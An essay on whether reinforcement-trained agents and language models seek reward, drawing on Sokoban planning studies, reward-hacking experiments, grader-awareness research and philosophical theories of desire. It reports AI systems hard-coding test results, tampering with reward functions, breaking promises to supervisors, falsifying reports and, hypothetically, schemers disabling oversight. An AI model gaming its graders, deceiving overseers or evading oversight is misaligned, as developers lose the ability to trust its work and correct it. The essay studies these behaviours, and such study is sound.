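Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. One type of network learns to play it by model-free training, but has a memory and does several rounds of computation before each move. It solves more levels when it gets extra time to compute before its first move, which suggests that it plans.

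In 2024 the evidence was incomplete. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reported that such a network represents where it will push the boxes, and that altering this representation changes what the network does. But the researchers found no mechanism for comparing plans, and very little evidence of search.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's activity for each square, whether a box would next leave that square and in which direction. The predictions formed connected routes between boxes and targets. In some levels the network began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

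They also designed levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the network's activity to favour the long one. The agent then walked the long way in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 56 to 81 per cent, depending on which layer they edited. Random edits of similar size succeeded in at most about a third of attempts. The plans therefore help cause the behaviour.

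*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a network of this type plans. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route hits an obstacle, a negative signal spreads back along it and erases it. When two routes compete, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins, the kind of mechanism the 2024 study had looked for. Wiping the memory of the channels that store the routes cut the network's success rate by 57.6 per cent, while wiping the remaining channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. The researchers found the same main features in four other networks.

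This is much better evidence of a goal than anything in CoinRun, because the network finds different ways to reach the same end and drops ones that won't work. Taufeeque and colleagues even call it a *mesa-optimizer*, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning.

They also found a mismatch with the reward. Each step in Sokoban reduces the reward by 0.1, so a planner that added up its reward would rate a long route below a short one. But the strength of this network's routes doesn't reflect their length. It usually takes the shorter route only because that route joins up first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two. The reward encouraged both getting boxes onto targets and taking short routes. Even if the network has the goal of getting boxes onto targets, its preference for short routes looks more like a by-product of how it plans.

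The Sokoban studies leave open exactly what the network's goal is. Training rewarded getting boxes onto targets. Langosco and colleagues separated the coin from what usually went with it, but the Sokoban researchers didn't do the same for the targets, and a network could plan just as carefully for something that merely went with them.

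## Do language models trained on rewards seek the reward?

The CoinRun agent could hardly have wanted its reward signal, since nothing suggests that its small network could represent one. We can't assume the same of language models, because they learn about reward in pretraining, before their reinforcement learning begins. When they are then trained on tasks such as fixing bugs, a *grader* scores each answer. The grader may be a set of tests that the model's code has to pass, or a second model that judges the answer. Most recent models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and this reasoning is sometimes about what the grader will reward.

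### Three explanations of a high score

Suppose a model has to write a function that adds two numbers, and the grader runs ten tests on it. One test wrongly requires 2 + 2 to equal 5. A correct function passes nine tests, while one that returns 5 for 2 + 2 but adds correctly in every other case passes all ten. A model that writes this special case has hacked its reward, but it could have done so for at least three reasons.

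The model may *want the task done*, and think that someone who supplies a test wants code that passes it. It may *want the grader's approval*, and expect the special case to score higher. Or it may be repeating a *reinforced trick*. If earlier training rewarded special cases whenever a test disagreed with the code, the model might now write one as automatically as the CoinRun agent goes right. When all ten tests are correct, a model of any of these kinds would write a correct function and get full marks, so we need to change the situation to tell them apart.

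| Change | Wants the task done | Wants approval | Reinforced trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model comes to believe that the grader rewards something the user doesn't want | Does what the user wants | Does what the grader rewards | Carries on as before |
| The user explains that the odd test is a mistake | Stops writing the special case | Still writes it if the grader will reward it | Probably still writes it |
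| A new loophole appears, unlike any in training | Leaves it alone | Uses it | Doesn't respond to it |

These predictions are rough because a trick can be very broad. A model that had learned to find out what the grader checks and then supply it would behave almost exactly like one that wanted approval. Whether the first model had a desire would depend on one's theory of desire.

Wanting approval also differs from wanting the reward signal. A model that wanted only the signal would be willing to secretly alter the score the grader recorded, but one that wanted approval would have no reason to. Few experiments give models the opportunity to do this.

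### Why training leaves the motive open

The AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris have a *behavioral selection model* of how AIs get their motives. It concerns *cognitive patterns*, meaning ways of thinking that drive a model's actions. Mallen and Shlegeris ask which patterns lead to the kind of behaviour in training that causes training to keep them. Mallen describes three in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*:

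- *Fitness-seekers* aim, for its own sake, at continuing to influence the model's behaviour after training, or at something that leads closely to this, such as reward.
- *Schemers* aim at the same influence as a means to power, which they could use for almost any long-term goal.
- *Kludges* aim at a collection of narrower things that happened to pay off in training, such as hard-coding test results and flattering the user.

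All of these would write the special case in the addition task if that was what training rewarded. But Mallen expects them to behave very differently from each other once the model is in use. A schemer might try to disable the systems that oversee it. A capable reward seeker would find creative new ways to get reward as they became available. A kludge probably wouldn't carry out any plan very unlike what it did in training.

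Mikulik's mazes with red exits had already shown that training can't separate goals that lead to the same behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris extend the point to motives that a model could have only if it understood its own training. But their account doesn't determine how likely each motive is. Mallen also says that it omits the effect of an AI's own reflection, which might be the main influence on what AIs want, and anything like culture, which explains much of what people want.

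### Is hacking evidence of reward seeking?

Reward hacking can naturally be read as reward seeking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) describes a policy that hacks as maximizing reward, just as its developers are training it to do. On this account, the only problem is that the reward they give isn't the one they want. If they add a monitor that reads the chain of thought, its output becomes part of the reward, and the policy maximizes the new total. Some critics of Turner's 2022 essay say more bluntly that language models do optimize reward and that this is why they hack.

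Turner replied in 2025 that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. In *specification gaming*, a model finds an unintended solution that scores well, such as hard-coding the answers to tests. In *reward optimization*, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function. He thinks nearly all the hacking people have observed is specification gaming, and he had made no prediction about that in his essay.

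Turner is right that the special case in the addition task doesn't show that a model seeks reward, since a model would also write it if training had simply reinforced that trick. But the special case doesn't rule out reward seeking either. A model might write it because it expected the grader to reward it, and Turner accepts that this would be reward optimization even if the model never touched the scoring system. He also says that nobody knows how to test reliably why a model acted as it did. So when he calls the observed hacking basically pure specification gaming, he can only be describing the behaviour, and the motive is still unknown.

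Turner's best evidence is about reward tampering. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic gave models increasingly serious opportunities to game their training, beginning with flattery, and then tested whether they would rewrite their own reward function. By Turner's count, they did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a strong general drive for the reward signal in those models, but they predate the use of reinforcement learning on coding tasks at anything like the present scale.

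Reinforcement can teach a model to tamper with its reward when doing so increases the reward. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, describes four "vulnerability games", each with a loophole. In one of them, the loophole involves tampering with the reward. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being instructed to. We would expect this whatever the models wanted, as with the robot that bumps its reward button early in training.

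A developer can also produce something close to a reward seeker on purpose. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on invented documents about errors in reward models, and then trained it to exploit those errors. Anthropic researchers later repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using documents that described 52 such errors. The researchers deliberately trained these models to please their graders, so the models aren't evidence of what ordinary reinforcement produces.

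### The same reward can teach different things

In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to hack the reward in the kind of coding environments the company uses for real training. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reports that the models also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to coding. One remedy was *inoculation prompting*, wording the training prompt so that the hack no longer goes against the developers' instructions. The hack still earned the same reward, but the model misbehaved less in other situations.

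What a model learns seems to depend partly on how it understands its own action. Rewarding a hack also rewards disobedience if the prompt forbids hacking, but not if the prompt permits it. If training had taught only a narrow trick, the wording should have made little difference, because the trick wouldn't have spread to other behavior in either case. This still doesn't show that the misbehaving models wanted reward, since they might have learned to ignore rules in general.

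*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the remedy as only a partial fix. In a study by Jose and Stastny, cited in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), documents that presented hacking as acceptable did not prevent the wider misbehaviour once a model had learned to hack.

*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes an experiment that reinforced no hacks. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems in which one test was wrong. They added an instruction to pass the tests even if that required a special case, and the model hacked 28 per cent of the time. They kept only the honest solutions, which they checked by hand, leaving 146 examples. They then trained the model on these examples without the added instruction. On new problems of the same kind, the model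 hacked much more than before training. When the researchers left the instruction in place during training, hacking fell.

The model was trained to imitate selected answers, which works much like REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for honest solutions and 0 for hacks. The reasoning before the honest solutions probably caused the extra hacking. The model mentioned the tests in half of the chains of thought, stated an intention to pass them in 32 per cent, and identified one as incorrect in 20 per cent. In one example, the model notices that a test gives 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0, considers a workaround, and then writes a correct function. Training on this answer strengthens the thought about a workaround along with the correct function.

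Turner, who suggested the idea for the project and mentored it, counts the result as a success for his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. The result does show that two sets of equally honest solutions can push a policy in different directions, so an account of training based only on final answers is incomplete. But the reasoning was part of the text the model learned to imitate. One reader pointed out that strengthening a *written* line of reasoning isn't the same as strengthening the internal computation that produced it, because an update could make the same words more likely in some other way. The researchers didn't try training on the solutions alone, which would have helped show how much the written reasoning mattered.

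The effect also depended on how much a model hacked before training. GPT-4o hacked more after training on the same examples, whereas GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot, hacked less. It seems that thinking about tests increased hacking while the honest solutions reduced it. The researchers say this is almost certainly not why the most advanced models hack today.

Khursheed and colleagues examined how far rewarded hacking spreads to new problems. They trained versions of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow a written "constitution" that included a rule against gaming evaluations. They then trained both these versions and the original model in coding environments that rewarded hacks. The original model's hack rate rose from 3 to 38 per cent on one set of new coding problems whose tests contradicted the task. The models with the constitution also learned to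 hack, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following it.

On short writing tasks with an exploitable scoring rule, however, the models with the constitution still hacked less than the original model after the same coding training. One task was to write a thank-you note, which earned points for words like "grateful". If the coding training had given the models a general desire for approval, we might have expected them to lose that restraint. They seem instead to have learned something mainly about coding, though a desire for approval could be active in some contexts and not in others.

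Models also differ in how far their hacks generalise. According to EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, OpenAI's gpt-oss models trained on one set of exploits became much more likely to use others, whether or not anyone asked them to hack. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models did so only when explicitly asked. Narrow tricks therefore explain Qwen 3's behaviour fairly well, but the gpt-oss models learned something broader.

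### Models that reason about their graders

A model's chain of thought may be evidence of its motive. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, call reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task *metagaming*. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and newer models during training meant to improve their abilities. Metagaming increased over some of this training, and OpenAI's version of the post reports the increase in alignment tests, capability tests and games.

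An earlier study by the two organisations, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), tried to train models not to misbehave covertly. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary, the training carried over to new situations less well when the model was more aware of its graders. This fits the approval hypothesis, because a model that wanted approval might learn from such training only that this grader dislikes covert behaviour.

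Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, show signs of grader awareness, sometimes without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning, it found such signs in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. So at least one policy represents its grader and relies on that representation to score well. Mikulik and Ringer had thought it impossible or unlikely that a policy would do this with the reward itself. But a policy could use information about its grader without caring much about the grader's approval, as a student can with an examiner.

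Similar behaviour has appeared outside training. OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked into why. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents' main motive seemed to be interest in how their evaluation's scorer worked.

Turner warns that even an explicit mention of reward is ambiguous. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating descriptions of AIs in its training text, or expressing a desire for reward as a means to something else. The remark conflicts with his 2022 essay only if the model wants reward for its own sake.

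*Demand characteristics* offers an explanation from psychology. People in experiments often guess what the study is about and change their behaviour to match. Language models can make similar guesses because they know about alignment tests from pretraining. When a guess happens to lead to a high-scoring answer, reinforcement strengthens the habit of guessing. The essay argues that this explains the results of the 2025 anti-scheming study better than scheming does, because it requires no misaligned goal. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out that the models want approval. A person who guesses a study's purpose in order to give the experimenter what she wants is seeking approval in the ordinary sense.

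Metagaming can also occur without much hacking. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical reading of the published transcripts, quotes a statement that successful reward hacking remained very rare during the relevant part of training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya themselves say that metagaming does no harm in itself. A comment on *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* adds that the model often convinces itself that a misaligned action is what its developers really wanted. If it sincerely believes this, it is hard to tell whether it is seeking approval or trying to do the task as it understands it.

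*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* removes some of this ambiguity with a simple test. The model has to output one kind of number, such as an odd one, but the prompt also contains a stray line of data suggesting that a grader will reward the other kind. Late versions of o3, saved before its safety training, followed this hint more often than early versions or the released o3. They followed it when the data had a label such as "score" or "grade", but not "cost" or "loss", so they weren't following just any hint they noticed. Late versions still sometimes followed it when the prompt made clear that doing so would be misaligned.

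A model that wanted only to do the task would have given the number the instruction asked for. The result fits wanting approval better, though a habit of raising anything that looks like a score would also explain it. The prompt is also so short that a model could interpret the purpose of the test in many ways.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, ran the most direct test so far. They define reward seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is stricter than Turner's 2022 definition of a reward optimizer, which doesn't require the model to represent reward at all. But it is also looser, because a model can be somewhat reward-seeking without reliably choosing reward over the task.

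Their test changes the models' beliefs and measures how their behaviour changes. The researchers trained the models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that described what people and graders prefer but never showed an AI acting on it. They didn't put this information in the prompt because capable models tend to suspect a trap. In one case, GPT-5.5 recognised such a prompt as a test and wrote its code in the style users were said to like.

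One set of documents might describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. A second copy of the model trains on documents with these preferences swapped. The measure of reward seeking is then

gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate of comprehensions when the users prefer them

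If the first copy uses comprehensions 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of 0, and one that sided with users would have a negative gap. The swap matters because, in early trials with only one set of preferences, models inferred that everyone else shared them. A model that had learned that graders like comprehensions could then write them to please users.

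For most comparisons the researchers convert the rates into log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent multiplies the odds by 1.5, and so does a rise from 98 to about 98.7 per cent. Without the conversion, a model that already used comprehensions almost all the time would barely seem to respond.

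To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI: one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right target every time. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version and a lean towards the grader in the original model. That is plausible, but it suggests that the change in the gap from one version of a model to another is more informative than the size of the gap in any one version.

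They then tested four versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, all before safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on. Gaps between other pairs, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little, so the models weren't just becoming more responsive to authority in general. The growth was clear in two of the four main sets and mixed in the other two.

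Another experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could not complete its task without that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty. The other set described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

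| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 9 per cent is more informative than the 87 per cent. The late version broke its promise about as often as 87 per cent before it saw any documents, and breaking it also got the task done. Where the rate was 9 per cent, the model usually kept its promise and left the task unfinished, even though the documents described a leadership that wanted it finished. A model that cared only about the task, or that had a fixed habit of finishing by any means, wouldn't have done this.

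The material about honesty probably made the model somewhat more honest, since the early version broke its promise much less often after either set of documents. But both sets discussed honesty, so this can't easily explain the 78-point difference between them. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

The test also provides evidence on whether hacking is just a set of tricks. Redwood Research had trained two models to cheat on coding tests. This training raised the average gap on comprehensions from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The documents never mentioned the cheating, and nobody had rewarded either model for following a grader's taste in coding style. A narrow trick for passing tests shouldn't have made gpt-oss-120b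 so much more responsive to that taste. The result for Kimi is harder to interpret, partly because documents about OpenAI's graders may be less relevant to a model that OpenAI didn't train.

Hacking and reward seeking can still occur separately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of a model that always skips difficult tests out of habit, without thinking about reward. A reward seeker, meanwhile, may behave impeccably if it thinks the grader rewards good behaviour.

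The evidence that reward seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one family of models, on fairly short tasks. The versions of o3 studied had no safety training, and the released o3 followed the hint less often in the toy environment. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the models' beliefs. But the results are hard to explain if these models only wanted to do their tasks or only ran narrow tricks. The best of the three explanations for the late versions of o3 and the gpt-oss-120b hacker is that they wanted the grader's approval.

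They don't show that any model wants the reward *signal*. The reward always matched the grader's preferences, and no model had the chance to raise its score without satisfying the grader. Only a model that tried to influence the signal itself would count against Turner's current prediction, so they don't refute it. The honesty experiment comes close to his original definition of a reward optimizer, because the late version usually gave up the task for what it expected the grader to reward. But the experiment used only one kind of task and relied on beliefs that the researchers had planted, so it can't show that the model would make this choice reliably.

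### Is approval an end or a means?

A model might satisfy its grader because it wants approval for its own sake, or because it expects approval to protect some further goal, for example by helping it avoid training that would change its values. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both cases, and their test can't distinguish them, since either kind of model would follow the grader.

In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one commenter argued that the late versions of o3 probably wanted reward for its own sake, because a schemer would avoid such an obvious hack for fear of exposing its misalignment and prompting its developers to correct it. Another participant replied that a schemer might reasonably expect nobody to order expensive retraining over a toy example. A model that started with a long-term goal might also come to seek reward by habit,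 without reasoning about that goal each time, because seeking reward works so well in training. The same participant doubted that these versions of o3 were capable enough to pursue a long-term goal covertly, but concluded that "we can't tell what it is".

In principle, one could have the model evaluated by a grader whose verdict will change nothing in the model or in the world. A model that values approval for its own sake should still try to please that grader, whereas a schemer would have no reason to. But the model would have to believe that the verdict didn't matter. Late versions of o3 reasoned at great length about what their testers wanted them to think, so it would be hard to know whether they believed it.

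## Does a reinforcement learner have desires at all?

By the end of its reinforcement learning, o3 behaved much like something that wanted its grader's approval. Whether it really wanted approval depends partly on whether a trained program can want anything. Theories of desire differ on this, and even those that imply a program has desires often differ on what it desires.

Five systems illustrate the differences. The simplest is a program that moves a dot left or right along a corridor of five squares and gets a reward of 1 when the dot reaches the last square. It uses an *actor-critic* design, in which the policy is called the actor and a critic learns a value for each square. Once the actor has learned to go right, a discount factor of 0.9 gives the first four squares values of about 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The other systems are the CoinRun agent during training, AlphaGo during a match,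 a language model during training with a grader, and the same language model after its developers have fixed its weights (the parameters that training adjusts) and released it.

The last column of the table shows only whether each system is an agent, according to the account Butlin (2022) defends in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*.

| System | Original reward theory | Revised reward theory | Action theory | Agent, for Butlin? |
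|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor program, in training | Wants to reach the last square, if the reward code is part of the learner | Wants to reach the last square, if the critic's predictions count | Wants to reach the last square, if a bare disposition is enough | Yes |
| CoinRun agent, in training | Wants the coin, if the reward code is part of the learner | Wants to be just left of the end wall, if the critic's predictions count | Wants to go right, if this isn't just a habit | Yes |
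| AlphaGo, during a match | Wants nothing, because it isn't learning | Wants to win | Wants to win | Probably |
| Language model, in training with a grader | Wants what the grader rewards, if the grader is part of the learner | Unclear, because it may have no critic | Wants whatever it acts to bring about, perhaps approval | Yes, with reservations |
| Same model, weights fixed | Wants nothing, unless it learns within a conversation | Unclear | Wants the same as before | Yes, with the same reservations |

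Hedonic theories would say in every row that the system wants nothing unless it can feel pleasure. Tan argues in *Can machines have desires?* that pleasure isn't needed. In a 1991 study, patients addicted to heroin pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes for a dose of morphine so small that they rated it worthless. Tan concludes that the dose was a reward for them even though they didn't enjoy it. But the evidence that it was a reward is that they worked for it, which a hedonic theorist could attribute to compulsion.

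Haas's theory, which identifies desires with attributions of reward or expected value, would imply the most desires. The corridor program assigns a value to every square on the way to the last one, so on this theory it would want to be in each of them.

### Who has to recognise the reward?

When Juan's partner smiles, Juan's own brain recognises the smile and produces the learning signal. In CoinRun, the game's code checks whether the character is touching the coin and, if so, sends the number 10 to the training process. The network might also represent coins, but that representation would play no part in producing the 10. If a programmer changed the code to reward touching an enemy, training would start to favour running into enemies, whatever the network represented.

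This is a problem for the original reward theory because, in Schroeder's definition, an organism makes something a reward by using its own capacity to represent that thing. If the learner is just the network, the CoinRun agent hasn't made anything a reward. The same is true of almost every artificial learner, since outside code or a person usually supplies the reward.

A reward theorist could reply that the learner includes the reward code. Human reward systems have parts too. Juan's dopamine cells, for example, rely on other cells to recognise the smile. The code's check for contact with the coin is a very simple representation of the character touching the coin, and it drives learning. On this reply, the network and the code together want the coin.

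But this reply makes it hard to say where the learner ends. Suppose a person watches Turner's robot and presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in the bin. The representation that drives the robot's learning is in the person's head. If we count the person as part of the learner, we have to say the robot wants rubbish in the bin because its trainer can see the bin. That seems wrong, just as it would be wrong to say a dog wants to sit neatly because its owner can tell when it has.

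Moving the code into the robot doesn't help much either. An engineer could give the robot its own rubbish detector, wired only to the part that adjusts its policy. The robot would do exactly what it did before, and it would be odd if the detector had given it a desire.

A better requirement might be that the representation that drives learning is also available to guide what the learner does. Juan can use his representation of the smile to look for another smile, remember this one or wonder what it meant. The CoinRun network has no access to the game's check for contact with the coin, so it would not meet this requirement, and neither would the robot with the isolated detector. A language model might come closer if its developers used a copy of the model as its grader, because the ability that recognised a good answer would then also help to produce one.

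Butlin's *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017) distinguishes desires from basic drives, such as the drive for food, partly because experiments on how animals learn the value of incentives show that desires and drives influence action differently. Butlin counts this sharp distinction as an advantage of his account over Schroeder's theory. An external reward function resembles a drive in that it can shape what a learner comes to pursue without being one of the learner's desires.

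Tan is more willing to credit machines with desires, and argues that actor-critic learners represent things as rewards. The argument relies on *teleosemantics*, a family of theories on which what a state represents depends on its function. It is most convincing for the critic, whose estimates plausibly have the function of predicting reward.

The learner calculates a prediction error using its own value estimates and a reward that comes from outside. So even if the critic represents things as rewarding, that supports a theory about expected reward, such as Pober's, more than it supports the original theory.

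### The coin, the wall or the right?

For the sake of argument, suppose the CoinRun agent includes the game's reward code. We can then work out what each theory implies the agent wants.

On the original theory, the agent wants the coin, because touching it contributes 10 to the learning signal every time, even when the critic has learned to predict it. If the researchers moved the coin while training continued, touching it would still contribute 10. The theory therefore implies that an agent running straight past a coin wants that coin, much as it implies that Marge wanted frog legs before she had tried them.

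On the revised theory, the agent wants what its critic predicts will be rewarding. The critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the end wall, so being at that spot is the best candidate for what the agent wants. Pober might object that the spot is only a cue for the coin, as the light is for the juice. But nothing in the critic's estimates seems to identify the coin as what comes next.

The action theory gives a third answer. The agent keeps going right even when it can pass through the wall, so it is disposed to get further right, and the theory counts that as its desire. The three theories therefore attribute three different desires to the same agent, which acts on only one of them.

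A desire doesn't always have to lead to action, so this doesn't refute either reward theory. But Pober's own argument about timing counts against the revised theory's conclusion.

On that argument, desires are predictions because predictions can move us to act. But the critic's predictions don't move the CoinRun agent to act. PPO uses them only to calculate updates, so deleting the critic's output after training wouldn't change the agent's moves. This critic affects behaviour only by training it, which is how Pober thinks received reward affects ours. By his own standard, he should probably deny that the critic's predictions are desires and say that the CoinRun agent wants nothing.

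AlphaGo suits his theory much better, because its value network guides its choices.

Butlin's talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* uses the same example. Butlin asks what an experience that feels good or bad must do, besides being conscious, and answers, roughly, that it must pick out something actual or imagined, motivate the system to treat that thing as good or bad, and feed into further thinking. AlphaGo's value network is a candidate because it evaluates possible positions and so affects which moves AlphaGo makes. It does this during a match, with no reward signal and no learning.

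In the talk, Butlin is more doubtful about the action values of a *deep Q-network*, a neural network trained by Q-learning. These values come at the end of the evaluation, so Butlin compares them to feelings of motivation. Such a feeling may be a desire even if it isn't an experience of something as good. A revised reward theorist could therefore count both AlphaGo's evaluations and a Q-learner's as desires, since both guide what the system does.

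### Does desire end when learning ends?

Langosco and colleagues stopped training their agent before they tested it on levels where they had moved the coin. The original theory implies that the agent wanted the coin during training and wanted nothing afterwards, even though it would have behaved the same way on any given level. The theory also implies that a language model would lose all its desires when its developers copied it to the servers that run it for the public.

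The theory's defenders might say that the disposition to learn is still there but masked, just as a glass packed in foam is still fragile. Suppose a drug stopped a woman's brain from learning anything from reward for an afternoon. She would surely still want her lunch. A reward theorist can agree, because the connections that make food a reward for her are still in place and would cause learning again once the drug wore off.

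A released model is different because nothing in it determines what it would learn from. Its developers could connect the CoinRun network to code that either rewards or punishes touching coins, and it would learn to seek or avoid them accordingly. The woman's brain keeps its own reward connections while the drug is working, but the network's reward connections were only in the training code.

Another option is to appeal to the system's past learning, as Butlin (2022) does for a similar question about agency. He prefers to define agents as things whose outputs result from the right kind of learning, so a system remains an agent after its developers freeze it. If agents were instead defined as things that can still learn in the right way, freezing the system would end its agency. On Butlin's definition, a system in training becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what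 it does.

A reward theorist could copy this and say that a system wants the rewards that shaped its present dispositions. But then the frozen CoinRun agent would still want the coin, which is hard to believe because it can no longer learn from coins and mostly ignores them. The change would also reverse what the original theory implies about Marge, since frog legs had not shaped her dispositions before the dinner.

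An account based on history also has to treat some systems differently even though they behave identically. Butlin considers a system that learns by supervised training to copy everything a reinforcement learner does. He denies that the copy is an agent, because its learning was never sensitive to the consequences of its outputs. He also accepts that a perfect replica of a living adult, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. These claims are reasonable if agency depends on the standards by which we judge a system's performance. Similar claims about desire are harder to accept, because the replica would seem to want water when it walked to the nearest tap and drank.

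The remaining option is to accept that frozen systems want nothing. Schroeder might not mind, because he puts little weight on intuitions about imaginary creatures. But he would also have to say this of real systems, such as AlphaGo in the middle of a match or a language model that has spent hours working around obstacles to finish a task.

### Learning within a conversation

A language model with fixed weights can still learn in one sense. If someone gives it a few examples in a prompt, it often picks up the pattern and applies it for the rest of the conversation, an ability called *in-context learning*. Only the model's internal activity changes as the prompt gets longer.

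Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, investigated whether this kind of learning can involve reward prediction errors. They had Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, play a simple text-based game. The model first chose left or right to enter one of two states, a choice that never earned a reward, and then chose left or right again for a reward. They ran the game 100 times for 30 rounds each, making the choices at random in the first seven rounds to help the model explore. A learner that learned only from immediate reward would have no reason to prefer either first choice, whereas one that passed value back from later rewards, as Q-learning does, would learn which state to enter.

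Llama did significantly better than chance and often found the best strategy, but a smaller version with 8 billion parameters did not. Q-learning predicted Llama's choices better than a rule based only on immediate rewards, and much better than a rule that repeated earlier choices.

The researchers then examined the model's internal activity using *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that describe this activity in terms of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature, in the 34th of the model's 80 layers, had a correlation of 0.58 with the Q-learning model's prediction error, which therefore accounts for about a third of the feature's variation. The best match among so many features could be a coincidence, but the researchers also tested how the feature affected play. When they switched it off, Llama played significantly worse and less like a Q-learner. Switching off the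 layer's least correlated feature did not make its play less like a Q-learner's.

This could help the original reward theory with both of its problems. The rewards appear in the prompt, so the model itself represents them, and they change its later choices without changing its weights. It helps the revised theory even more, because Demircan and colleagues also found features that tracked the expected value of actions. Butlin's talk mentions a related technique, *algorithm distillation*, in which a network of the same general type as a language model can link rewards with its earlier observations and actions, and choose differently as a result.

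It isn't clear, though, that Llama wanted the reward for its own sake, since it was prompted to maximize reward. If it were instead prompted to score as few points as possible and the feature then rose with each loss, what counted as a reward would depend on the instruction. The desire would look more like a willingness to follow instructions, with points as a means.

A second experiment raises the question of whose desire an error signal reflects. Researchers trained 50 Q-learning programs to reach a goal in a grid of 25 squares, then gave Llama records of their moves and had it predict what they would do next. Llama predicted better when the records showed the true rewards than when they showed random ones. Some of its features had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the programs' prediction errors, and switching off four of these features made its predictions significantly worse. But Llama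 was tracking the programs' progress, and it could do this without wanting the reward itself, just as a spectator at a casino can track a gambler's good and bad surprises without caring whether he wins.

A third experiment involved no reward. Llama read a long random walk around a network of 15 named points and learned to predict the next point. Its features again resembled temporal-difference errors, this time for predictions of which points would come up later. A signal with the mathematical form of a prediction error may have nothing to do with reward, so finding one inside a language model doesn't show that the model wants anything. The same problem arose with dopamine and neutral cues.

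The first game is the most favourable case for the reward theory, because Llama chose for itself and learned from what it got. Any desire it had there would have ended with the conversation. Schroeder requires desires to be lasting features of a system, but a desire can be brief, and one that lasts for 30 rounds of a game arguably counts as a standing desire.

### Being an agent and acting for reasons

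Philosophers who doubt that a program has desires may still accept that it is an agent. Butlin starts from Dretske's account of agency, which requires a system to learn to produce an output in response to an inner state because that state correlates with some feature of the world. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition. AlexNet, a network trained on labelled images, also meets it by learning to output "panda" when it is in a state that correlates with pictures of pandas, but it doesn't seem to be an agent.

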